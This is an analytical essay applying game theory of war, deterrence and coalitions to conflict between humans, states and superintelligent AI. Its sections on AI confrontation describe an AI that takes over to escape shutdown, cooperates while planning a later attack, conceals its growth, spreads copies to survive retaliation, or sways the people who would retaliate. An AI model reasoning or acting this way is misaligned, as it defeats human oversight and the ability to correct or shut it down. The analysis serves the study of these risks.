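McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, extended the argument to a game with no fixed end and tested it on people. In their model a new prize appears every round. As long as both players remain, both have to pay for arms in every round, even at peace. A war destroys part of the current prize only, after which the winner collects every later prize in full and no longer needs arms. If *D* is the amount that war destroys and *A* is what the two players together spend on arms per round, war is preferable when

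δ > *D*/(*D* + *A*).

Put differently, the players fight if the damage is less than the arms spending that war would save in all later rounds.

In the experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, were paired for a series of matches. The prize was 100 points a round, each student spent 30 a round on arms, and a fight destroyed 30, so the threshold was 30/90, or one third. The instructions avoided the language of war and had students choose once per match between "split" and "flip". If both split, each got 20 points in every round (half the prize minus the 30 spent on arms). If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that.

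| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought far more often when the match could continue. McBride and Skaperdas had taken the three continuation probabilities from an experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, in which a longer expected future made people cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The difference between 63% and 66% was not statistically significant, though fighting had become much more attractive, possibly because some students disliked the risk. Of the 72 students, 39 fought more often in both of the longer conditions than in the one-round condition, five never fought and three always did.

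The experiment shows that people respond to this incentive, but it can't show how common the incentive is, because the rules created it. They forced the students to pay for arms and gave them no way to disarm, negotiate or punish.

Real players would also choose how much to arm, and patience affects that choice. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, work out an example in which war destroys half of the current prize. Victory is worth 9.5 times one round's prize with a discount factor of 0.9, and 19.5 times with a discount factor of 0.95. Arms spending rises in proportion to the value of victory, which makes an armed peace more expensive and war more tempting.

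### Whether the threat of punishment could keep the peace

These models leave out punishment strategies such as grim trigger, which is a serious omission. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) includes them and assumes that diplomacy never fails, so the players always reach the best available equilibrium.

When players cannot eliminate each other, punishment is an effective deterrent to war. Even if war destroyed nothing, players with a discount factor of at least two thirds could live in peace without arms. Caro-Burnett and colleagues then add a random chance, in each round, that the winner of a war can pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser permanently. The players know before they arm whether elimination is possible in that round.

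Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 per round, war destroys 20 of it, eliminating the rival costs 50, and the discount factor is 0.9. Receiving half the prize every round forever is worth 500 to each player. If neither has arms, a player that acquires a few is certain to win. It gets 80 now, pays 50, and collects later prizes worth 900, for a total of 930. The victim can't punish it afterwards. Elimination would have to cost at least 480 to deter the attack, or 4,980 if the discount factor were 0.99. For any fixed cost, sufficiently patient players will fight at the first opportunity.

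They do so even though both would be better off at peace. When both expect a war of elimination, each spends 232.5 on arms and expects to gain 232.5 after that expense, less than half of the 500 that peace would have brought it.

The result depends on elimination being permanent. If the loser eventually recovers, it can punish the winner, and Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that cooperation becomes possible again, sometimes in cycles of peace and war. A rival AI that kept hidden backups might be hard to eliminate permanently. McBride and Skaperdas showed in their earlier paper that peace also becomes more likely if a player has to win several battles to eliminate its rival, because total victory then takes longer and uses more resources. Peace is still not certain, because only total victory ends the need for arms.

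### Unequal players and newcomers

The experiment used two equal players, but a superintelligence and its human rivals would be unequal. However, the threshold *D*/(*D* + *A*) does not depend on either side's chance of winning. A stronger player expects more from war, but it can also demand more in a settlement, so war still depends on whether the savings on arms exceed the damage.

Superiority affects the choice to attack through both of those quantities, but in opposite directions. A superintelligence might win quickly and with little damage, which favours war. It might also be able to guard against a weak rival with very little effort, so elimination would save it little. If war would destroy 10 and the two sides together spend 1 per round on arms, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so a very patient superintelligence would still attack.

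This reasoning holds only if the terms of peace can change with the balance of power. The laboratory game fixes an even split, so a player with a 90% chance of winning would expect 33 points from a single round of fighting and only 20 from peace. Humans who insisted on equal shares with a much stronger AI could therefore provoke a war that a less equal division would have prevented.

The models also leave out third parties, such as other powers that might punish the winner or new rivals that might appear. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) examines newcomers in a model of firms that can drive one another into bankruptcy. The firms' financial strength rises and falls by chance, so a firm with a clear advantage prefers to attack before its luck turns. If no new firms can enter and the strongest firm's chance of winning is high enough, patient firms start a price war almost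 at once and continue until at most one is left. In one of Wiseman's historical examples, a steamboat line run by Cornelius Vanderbilt at one point in the 1820s gave its passengers free travel and a free dinner, and its competitor collapsed.

The result can reverse if new firms can enter the market. A newcomer might risk a price war against one established firm but not against several, so the established firms have a reason to keep one another in business. A superintelligence that expected more AIs to appear might value its present rivals for the same reason, if it could count on them to resist newcomers. It would also gain less by eliminating them, because it would have to stay armed against newcomers anyway. Wiseman finds that firms can also keep cooperating when together they earn much more than a single survivor could.

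### When war could destroy most of what is at stake

Very destructive wars make settlement more attractive, but how much more depends on whether the damage lasts. Smith, Houser and colleagues point out in *The Costs of Conflict* that the destroyed part of the prize reappears in the next round in McBride and Skaperdas's model, whereas the loss is permanent in their own. The next table gives the smallest loss at which settling is as good as fighting under each assumption, for a prize of 100 and combined arms spending of 60 per round.

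| Discount factor | Loss in the first round only | Loss in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 180 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 540 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 5,940 | 59.4 |

If the prize recovers after a war, the war would have to destroy more than the whole prize to deter a player with a discount factor of 0.75, which is impossible. If the damage is permanent, the loss needed to deter the player never exceeds 60, the amount spent on arms. A war that permanently destroyed most of the prize would therefore be a bad choice at any level of patience. The same is true of a war that might kill both sides, because a player that cares only about average results considers a 70% chance of losing everything forever as bad as a certain permanent loss of 70%.

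Smith and colleagues also argue that heavier arms make wars more destructive, and they tested how this affects the choice to fight in an experiment with 108 students at George Mason University. Each student bought up to five units of arms at 10 points each and then chose whether to share a prize of 100 points or fight for it, with a 75% chance of another round. In one version, a fight permanently destroyed 10 points of the prize. In the other, it permanently destroyed 10 points for every unit of arms the two players had bought. Students chose to fight 72.4% of the time in the first version and 37.5% in the second.

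Much of that difference probably reflects how destructive the fights were. In the second version students bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed some 60 points instead of 10. Even then, they chose to fight more than a third of the time, although the model predicted that players would always settle.

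## Shifts in power and the timing of a first strike

The models so far have mostly held the balance of strength between the two sides constant, but with a superintelligence it would probably change. An AI may be growing stronger than the humans who built it, and a second AI may be catching up with the first. If both sides foresee the change, the side that is losing ground may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, even if eliminating its rival would save it no resources later.

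### Why a rising power cannot buy peace

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains such wars as a commitment problem. In its model, two states repeatedly divide a prize, and one of them is about to become stronger. In each round, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or starts a war. The winner of the war controls the prize from then on. Nobody can enforce an agreement about later rounds.

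Suppose the prize is worth 1 per round, both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 1, once. Controlling the prize forever is then worth 10. If the declining side has an 80% chance of winning now, war is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to it. From the next round on, its chance will be only 40%, so war will be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and the rising side will offer it a deal worth only 3. To prevent a war today, the rising side can give up at most this round's entire prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the declining side, which is less than the 7 it expects from war, so it attacks.

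If its chance of winning stayed at 80%, the best offer would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, more than the 7 it expects from war. With these numbers, even a fall from 80% to 76% is enough to start a war.

Both sides would sign a treaty that split the prize 75% to 25% forever, because the declining side would get 7.5 and the rising side 2.5, compared with 7 and 1 from war. But one round later, the rising side could insist on 70% of the prize, because the declining side would do no better by fighting than by accepting the other 30%. The declining side knows this in advance, so it does not trust the treaty.

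In this account, neither side is especially aggressive, and neither is mistaken about who is stronger or what the other wants. The declining side fights because it fears the terms of the peace it would have to accept. Fearon stresses that it need not expect to be attacked later.

The result holds even if the rising side does not make all the offers. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the most a rising side could credibly promise is everything except what it could get by fighting. In the example, the rising side could get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from a war in the next round, so it could promise its rival the other 5. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to the rival, which is still less than 7. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, prove that beyond a certain point no method of bargaining can secure a lasting peace, and this example is past that point.

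A slower shift in power would make peace easier to keep. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning fell evenly to 40% over five rounds. It could keep the whole prize for those five rounds and, on Powell's assumption, still expect 5 afterwards. Peace would then be worth about 7.05 to it, just enough to prevent a war.

In Powell's analysis, very patient players fight when the chance of winning shifts by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the prize that war would permanently destroy. A shift of 40 percentage points leads to war if war would destroy less than about 29% of the prize. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to cause it.

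The rising side can also try to remove its rival's reason to strike first. Fearon points out that the rising side may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. He interprets an old practice of European diplomacy this way, in which states that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Baliga and Sjöström mention that a rising side whose wealth lies mostly in the future could borrow to pay its rival now. However, the lender would need some assurance of repayment, which is the same commitment problem.

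### Humans facing a growing AI, and an AI facing a newcomer

Humans facing an AI that kept improving would be the declining side. The example would apply to them if they had an 80% chance of disabling the AI today and a 40% chance in the next round. They would have reason to act now even if they were sure the AI would never use force, because it could still demand better terms as it grew stronger. The AI would therefore have reason to slow its growth in a way that people could verify. It could also hide its growth. Fearon notes that states conceal their capabilities when revealing them would leave them open to attack.

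A leading AI would face the same problem as humans if a later AI was about to overtake it. The newcomer could offer to share computers or territory once it was stronger, but its offer would be no more credible than a rising state's. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends the argument to governments, holding that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one state develops a superintelligence. A foreign government might therefore attack an AI before the AI was strong enough to threaten anyone.

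Concessions can shift power too. If humans appeased an AI by giving it more computing power, they would strengthen its bargaining position in the next negotiation. This need not lead to war. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which territory makes its owner stronger, and the weaker side gives it up gradually without fighting, as long as small concessions bring only small gains in strength. A single concession that changes the balance sharply is more dangerous. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a jump of about 11 percentage points or more in one side's chance of winning would make war certain between patient players. Control of a large data centre might cause such a jump, while a slightly larger share of its computing time would not.

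It is hard to establish how often shifts in power cause wars by themselves. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon thinks their fear made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

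### A race between attack and defence

A declining state in Fearon's model can attack at once, but AIs might need time to prepare an attack, and their rivals could use that time to build defences. In 2023 the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein proposed the lag-attack-defence model of this race. In their model, an attack is any action that permanently disables an undefended rival, and a completed defence stops every later attack.

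The first AI needs some time to become capable of acting strategically, and then more time to plan and carry out an attack. The second AI starts later by a certain lag, needs the same time to become capable, and then has to build its defence. The time both need to become capable makes no difference, because it delays them equally. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose the second AI becomes capable 60 days after the first, an attack takes 10 days to prepare, and a defence takes 5. The first AI can strike on day 10, counting from the day it becomes capable, but its rival cannot have a defence until day 65, so the outcome is unipolar. If the lag is only 10 days and an attack takes 30, the defence is ready on day 15, before the first AI can strike, and both AIs survive.

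The leader has an advantage even if attack and defence are equally fast, because the defender starts late and must also catch up. In cyberwarfare, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attackers to have the advantage when both sides invest little, because each side will probably find different flaws in the defender's software. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws could reverse that advantage.

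The simplest version of the model assumes that the leading AI always attacks. In a later version, the leader weighs the possible results of an attack against peace. Suppose it values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 4. It should attack if its chance of success is above one third. If sanctions or retaliation reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, the leader needs a chance of success above 60%. Making failure worse for the leader is therefore one way to keep several AIs in existence.

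In another version, either AI can attack, defend or do something else. The second AI can win if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time, but it might be struck while it has no defence, so it will usually do better to protect itself. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead also has reason to defend, because its attack is less likely to work and it is more likely to need a defence. Having more rivals also favours defence, because an attacker must defeat all of them. With an independent 90% chance of defeating each rival, it would have only a 35% chance of defeating ten.

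Bargaining is the main thing missing from the model. AIs could avoid the losses of fighting by making a deal, perhaps one they could not break. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer with Fearon's argument that the weaker AI has no reason to make concessions if the leader will still gain by attacking afterwards, but they concede that profitable trade could change this. The model may also understate the leader's advantage, because a real leader could do far more than attack or defend. It could use its head start to gather information, acquire resources and influence people.

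The model also applies poorly to conflict between AIs and humans. Humans do not "become capable" on a particular date, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a struggle between the two to look more like a conventional war, in which no single defence decides the outcome.

### How fear can start a war

Fear of an attack in the near future can start a war even if the long-term balance of power is stable. Baliga and Sjöström call such a war preemptive and use "preventive" only for wars over a long-term shift in power. Preemptive wars require an advantage to striking first.

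Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face a gunfight. They cannot make a truce last, however often they expect to meet, because a betrayed gunslinger would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. Side A wins 70% of the time if it attacks first, and 40% if it is attacked. It will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.6, its expected gain from a surprise attack after subtracting the cost of war. Side B would win 60% of the time by attacking first, so it needs at least 0.5. Together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. In general, no peaceful division is stable if attacking first, rather than being attacked, improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell treats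 this as another shift in power, because a side that chooses to negotiate gives the other the chance to strike first.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every deal, since European states had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks such advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle. But fear can be dangerous even when both sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, as in the stag hunt. Jervis (1978) examines why in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. The dilemma is that measures which make one state safer tend to make others less safe. It is milder when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AIs might find it difficult to tell them apart, because searching software for flaws is useful for both.

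Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, calculate how much mistrust peace can survive. In their model a normal player gets 1 from mutual peace and 0 from mutual attack. If it attacks a peaceful opponent it gets *g*, which is less than 1, and if it stays peaceful and is attacked it loses *l*. There is also some chance that the opponent is a "bad" type that always attacks. A normal player is willing to stay peaceful only if it puts that chance at no more than

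(1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*).

If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2, the limit is 20%. If being attacked means elimination and *l* is 49.5, the limit falls to 1%. To avoid an attack, each side's estimate of the chance that the other is hostile must be below the limit. In the 1% case, even an AI with no doubts about humans would attack if they thought it more than 1% likely to be hostile, because it would expect them to attack.

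Taking turns can help, because a peaceful first move can reassure the second player if that player sees it. With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 2, the first player can then tolerate a 33% chance that the other is bad. The improvement disappears if the second player mistakes a peaceful move for an attack one time in six. When such encounters repeat, two normal players eventually learn to trust each other if they know about these mistakes, but a single mistake can start a conflict that never ends if they don't.

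Baliga and Sjöström show how fear can spread when players differ in how reluctant they are to attack. Suppose two equal players split a prize of 1 equally if neither attacks. War reduces each player's payoff by 0.28, and a player that strikes first wins 80% of the time. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.02. But if a player expects to be attacked, attacking too raises its chance of winning from 20% to 50%, a gain of 0.30. Attacking also reduces a player's payoff by an amount only that player knows, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.29.

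About 7% of players have a private cost below 0.02, so they attack whatever they expect the other player to do. Knowing this, players with slightly higher costs attack as a precaution, which raises the share to 14%. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 20%, and after about twenty steps it reaches 100%. War is then certain, although every player would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. If private costs ranged up to 0.4 instead, the process would stop with about 17% of players attacking, because the most reluctant players would stay peaceful even if they were sure the other player would attack.

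Fearon considers it far-fetched that two states in a pure stag hunt would fight when they could simply talk. That objection holds if each side is sure of the other's preferences. If one side might be hostile, talk is less useful, because a hostile AI would also claim to be peaceful. A signal that requires a sacrifice is more convincing. In a version of the model where players must mobilise before they can attack, some reluctant players leave themselves unable to attack to show that they are peaceful, if hostile types are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that talk and signals can reduce the danger, but that in general only a binding treaty removes it.

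### When an AI gains by confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single AI and the people who can shut it down. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every step that it keeps running. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability *p* in each step. It can instead take over, which always succeeds. Taking over loses it that step's reward and a further amount *C*, but nobody can shut it down afterward.

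With a discount factor of γ, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)), and taking over now is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. The AI gains by confrontation if *C* is below the threshold

*C\** = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of a takeover without cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
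| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | below 0 |

The patient AI in the first row would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown. The impatient one in the last row would not take over even if it lost no reward by doing so. Saklakov represents an AI that cares about people by making *C* so large that the AI never gains from confrontation.

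Humans respond to these incentives. Saklakov considers a game in which they either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and both sides know what the other stands to gain. Trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium if the AI would lose something by taking over, but not if it would lose nothing, because humans would then do better to act first. A loss from takeover does not guarantee peace, however. Suppose the AI in the second row would lose 20 by taking over. It prefers to cooperate, but if nervous humans took precautions that raised the risk of shutdown from 0.1% to anything above about 0.27%, it would prefer to attack.

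Assuming that a takeover always succeeds makes confrontation look too attractive. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the AI in the first row would need a chance of success above 51% to prefer confrontation, even if the attempt had no other downside. A weak AI's chance would be too low, which would be enough reason for it to cooperate.

The model also keeps the AI's abilities fixed, so the AI never gains by waiting. Saklakov acknowledges that growing abilities would complicate this. Suppose the AI in the first row has a 30% chance of success now and will have a 90% chance in ten steps, and that the risk of shutdown is the only downside of attacking. Attacking now is worth 29.7 and cooperating forever 50.25, but cooperating for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 82. Until it attacked, the AI would behave just like one that never intended to. Humans who suspected this would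 have the declining side's reason to strike during those ten steps, whatever the AI promised.

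## Deterrence and coalitions against the strongest

Instead of striking first, a side that fears an attack can try to deter it by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. It can also look for allies. Either approach might restrain a superintelligence that could defeat any one of its rivals.

### What deterrence requires

A threat of retaliation works only if the means of retaliating would survive the attack and the victim would know who attacked. The attacker must also believe that the victim would carry out the threat, and must value what it would lose more than what it would gain.

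Suppose a superintelligence would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. To retaliate, the victim must still have working weapons, identify the attacker, and carry out its threat. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the attacker faces retaliation 73% of the time. Its expected loss is 73, which is more than the 20 it would gain, so it does not attack. If each chance is only 50%, the expected loss falls to 12.5, which is less than the gain, so it attacks.

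*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the role of surviving weapons. Suppose an attack disarms the victim with probability π, costs *I* to launch, and brings destruction worth *D* on the attacker if it fails. The attacker gains only if victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, victory must be worth at least 102 to justify an attack that is 50% likely to succeed. That threshold falls to about 12 at 90% and about 2 at 99%. A small chance of failure would therefore deter a superintelligence only if it had little to gain from winning.

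*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the disagreement among experts about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others compare the discussion to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

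Copying would also weaken deterrence, because some copies would probably survive retaliation. Even if retaliation had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of an AI's fifty copies, it would have only a 0.5% chance of destroying them all. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself over the internet. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. Surviving copies could retaliate too, so the AI might deter humans more easily than they could deter it.

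Copying itself would not protect everything an AI might value. If Omohundro is right that each copy would protect itself, a copy might fear its own destruction even if the others survived. An AI that cared only about its goal would still need computers and electricity to pursue it, so it might fear the loss of power stations and chip factories. But humans need these too, so a superintelligence might doubt a threat to destroy them. It might also try to prevent the threat from being carried out by influencing the people responsible for doing so.

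Identifying the attacker could be just as hard. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. A victim that retaliated against the wrong country would leave the real attacker better off.

Deterrence also fails against an agent that expects to lose everything anyway. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI about to be replaced by a newer version might act against humans even if it was unsure its plan would work. To deter it, humans would have to let it keep something it valued as long as it behaved well.

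Bengio and colleagues argue that negotiation between humans and AIs depends on a balance of power. Peace between two self-preserving agents that can destroy each other can be stable, because neither can be sure of surviving a war. The balance disappears once one of them finds a reliable way to win. They acknowledge that very different species can live together, and that a predator depends on its prey not going extinct. But they think an invasive species is a better comparison, because developers design AIs to do what humans do, so the AIs would compete with humans and might not need them.

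### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

States could also use deterrence earlier, to stop one another from building a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by secretly degrading its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then bomb its data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

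Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave this way whether or not anyone plans it, because no major power would wait for a rival to become invincible. To make the resulting standoff less dangerous, they recommend that states tell one another what would provoke sabotage, agree to inspections, and build data centres far from cities. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human involvement.

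Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would stop it 80% of the time. Continuing is then worth 20 on average, compared with nothing for giving up. To deter the state, its rivals would have to inflict a further loss of more than 25 each time they stopped it.

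Sabotage might also only delay a project, as David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has called for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Developers who discovered sabotage could go back to the last undamaged version of their model. In its successful attack, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them. He concludes that an effective threat would have to extend to targets other than AI, which makes a wider war more likely. He would prefer states to set limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres.

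States may also find it hard to tell when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025 and developed for much less than comparable American models, surprised senior US officials. A state could start a war over a false alarm or lose its independence by missing a breakthrough. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side worries that the other is about to act.

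Even a state that knew when to attack might be deterred by the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider it possible that AI projects could become hard to sabotage by stealth or hacking, in which case only the threat of missiles would be left.

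Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics have relied too much on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, states sabotage a project before it succeeds, so they do not need weapons that survive an attack, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who carried it out. States also do not need to specify exactly what would trigger a response. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond.

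Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing about what a state has to lose. They argue that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would justify harsher measures. Those measures are the wider threats that Abecassis considers dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race itself, and that states would face it with or without MAIM.

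Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. MAIM could therefore deter people from building a superintelligence but would do little to restrain one that already existed.

Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. But well-protected data centres would be harder to shut down if the AI inside them turned against its owners.

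As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But states might risk war if they could see a rival's AI improving itself rapidly, much as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

States might also hold back without any threat from rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, even a state certain to win expects only 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is negative when *C* is above about 5.7. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If *C* is somewhat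 lower, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. If the states are evenly matched and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race.

### Three-way duels and coalitions

With three or more players, being the strongest can be a disadvantage. A well-known puzzle about a three-way duel shows why. Three people take turns shooting, from weakest to strongest, until only one is left. The weakest hits with probability 1/3, the middle one with probability 2/3, and the strongest never misses.

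The middle and strongest players should each shoot at the other, who is a greater danger than the weakest. The weakest should therefore miss on purpose. The middle player then has a 2/3 chance of killing the strongest. If he succeeds, the weakest shoots first in the resulting duel and has a 3/7 chance of winning. If the middle player misses, the strongest kills him, and the weakest has one shot at the strongest, with a 1/3 chance of hitting. The weakest player's overall chance of survival is (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or 39.7%. The middle player's is 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21, or 38.1%, and the strongest player's is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or 22.2%.

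| Weakest player's first shot | Weakest survives | Middle survives | Strongest survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| Aims at the strongest | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
| Aims at the middle player | 26.5% | 25.4% | 48.1% |

If the weakest player kills either opponent, he becomes the survivor's next target. Humans facing two hostile AIs might likewise do best to stay out of the fight until one has destroyed the other.

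The puzzle's assumptions limit this advice. The weakest player must still be dangerous to whichever stronger player survives. If he hit only 1% of the time, his chance of survival would be about 1.3%. The strongest player is also at a disadvantage because he shoots last. If he shot first, he would kill the middle player and have a 2/3 chance of survival. A superintelligence that could act before its rivals would be in this position. The puzzle also rules out peace by allowing only one survivor.

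Weaker players can do better by joining forces than by waiting. Scholars of international relations call this balancing. Each weaker state has reason to oppose the strongest because it might be the next victim, but each would like the others to do the fighting. The allies also have to consider what will happen to them after they win.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each player has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to one another, and they cannot make binding promises not to. Each player wants most to survive, and then to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

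If three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join the attack, so all three survive. If a superintelligence with a power of 10 joins them, the original three can eliminate it because their combined power is 12. They can trust one another afterwards because they will be back in the stable situation. If the superintelligence had a power of 13, it could eliminate all three.

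An alliance can fail because one member is too strong. Suppose the player with 5 had 8 instead. The three could still defeat the superintelligence, but the player with 8 would then eliminate the other two, who have 7 between them, so those two have no reason to join. In the model, the superintelligence and the players with 3 and 8 eliminate the player with 4, and no two of these three survivors can safely turn on the third.

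In this model, a two-member alliance is never safe for the weaker member. If humans helped one AI destroy another and the surviving AI was stronger than the humans, it would no longer need them. Humans would be safer in a group where no member had more than half the power. AIs might also form such a group without humans, especially if they could verify one another's intentions.

The superintelligence might save itself by giving up power. If it reduced its power from 10 to 4.5, while the others had 3, 4 and 5, the player with 5 would become the strongest and therefore the least attractive partner. The other three, including the superintelligence, would eliminate that player. The superintelligence would have to give up the power irreversibly, because otherwise the others would expect it to take the power back.

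### How decisive fighting is

In the coalition model, the side with slightly more power takes everything. Most conflicts are less decisive, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied what difference this makes in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). By anarchy he meant a situation in which several contenders hold resources, fight over them and have no ruler above them. Each contender divides its resources between production and fighting. If two contenders put efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, the resources they end up with are in the ratio

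*R*₁/*R*₂ = (*F*₁/*F*₂)^*m*.

The number *m* measures how decisive fighting is. Suppose two contenders hold 60% and 40% of the resources, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and always spend the same fraction on fighting. If *m* is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.22 after one round and 1.11 after two, so they move towards equality. If *m* is 2, the ratio rises to 2.25 after one round, about 5 after two and about 26 after three, so the stronger one soon has almost everything.

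Several contenders can therefore persist only if *m* is below 1. Hirshleifer's example of low decisiveness is the Western Front in the First World War, where trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Tanks and aircraft made fighting more decisive in the Second World War. For AIs, the comparable question is whether a small lead in cyberattacks or weapons design would bring a small gain or total victory.

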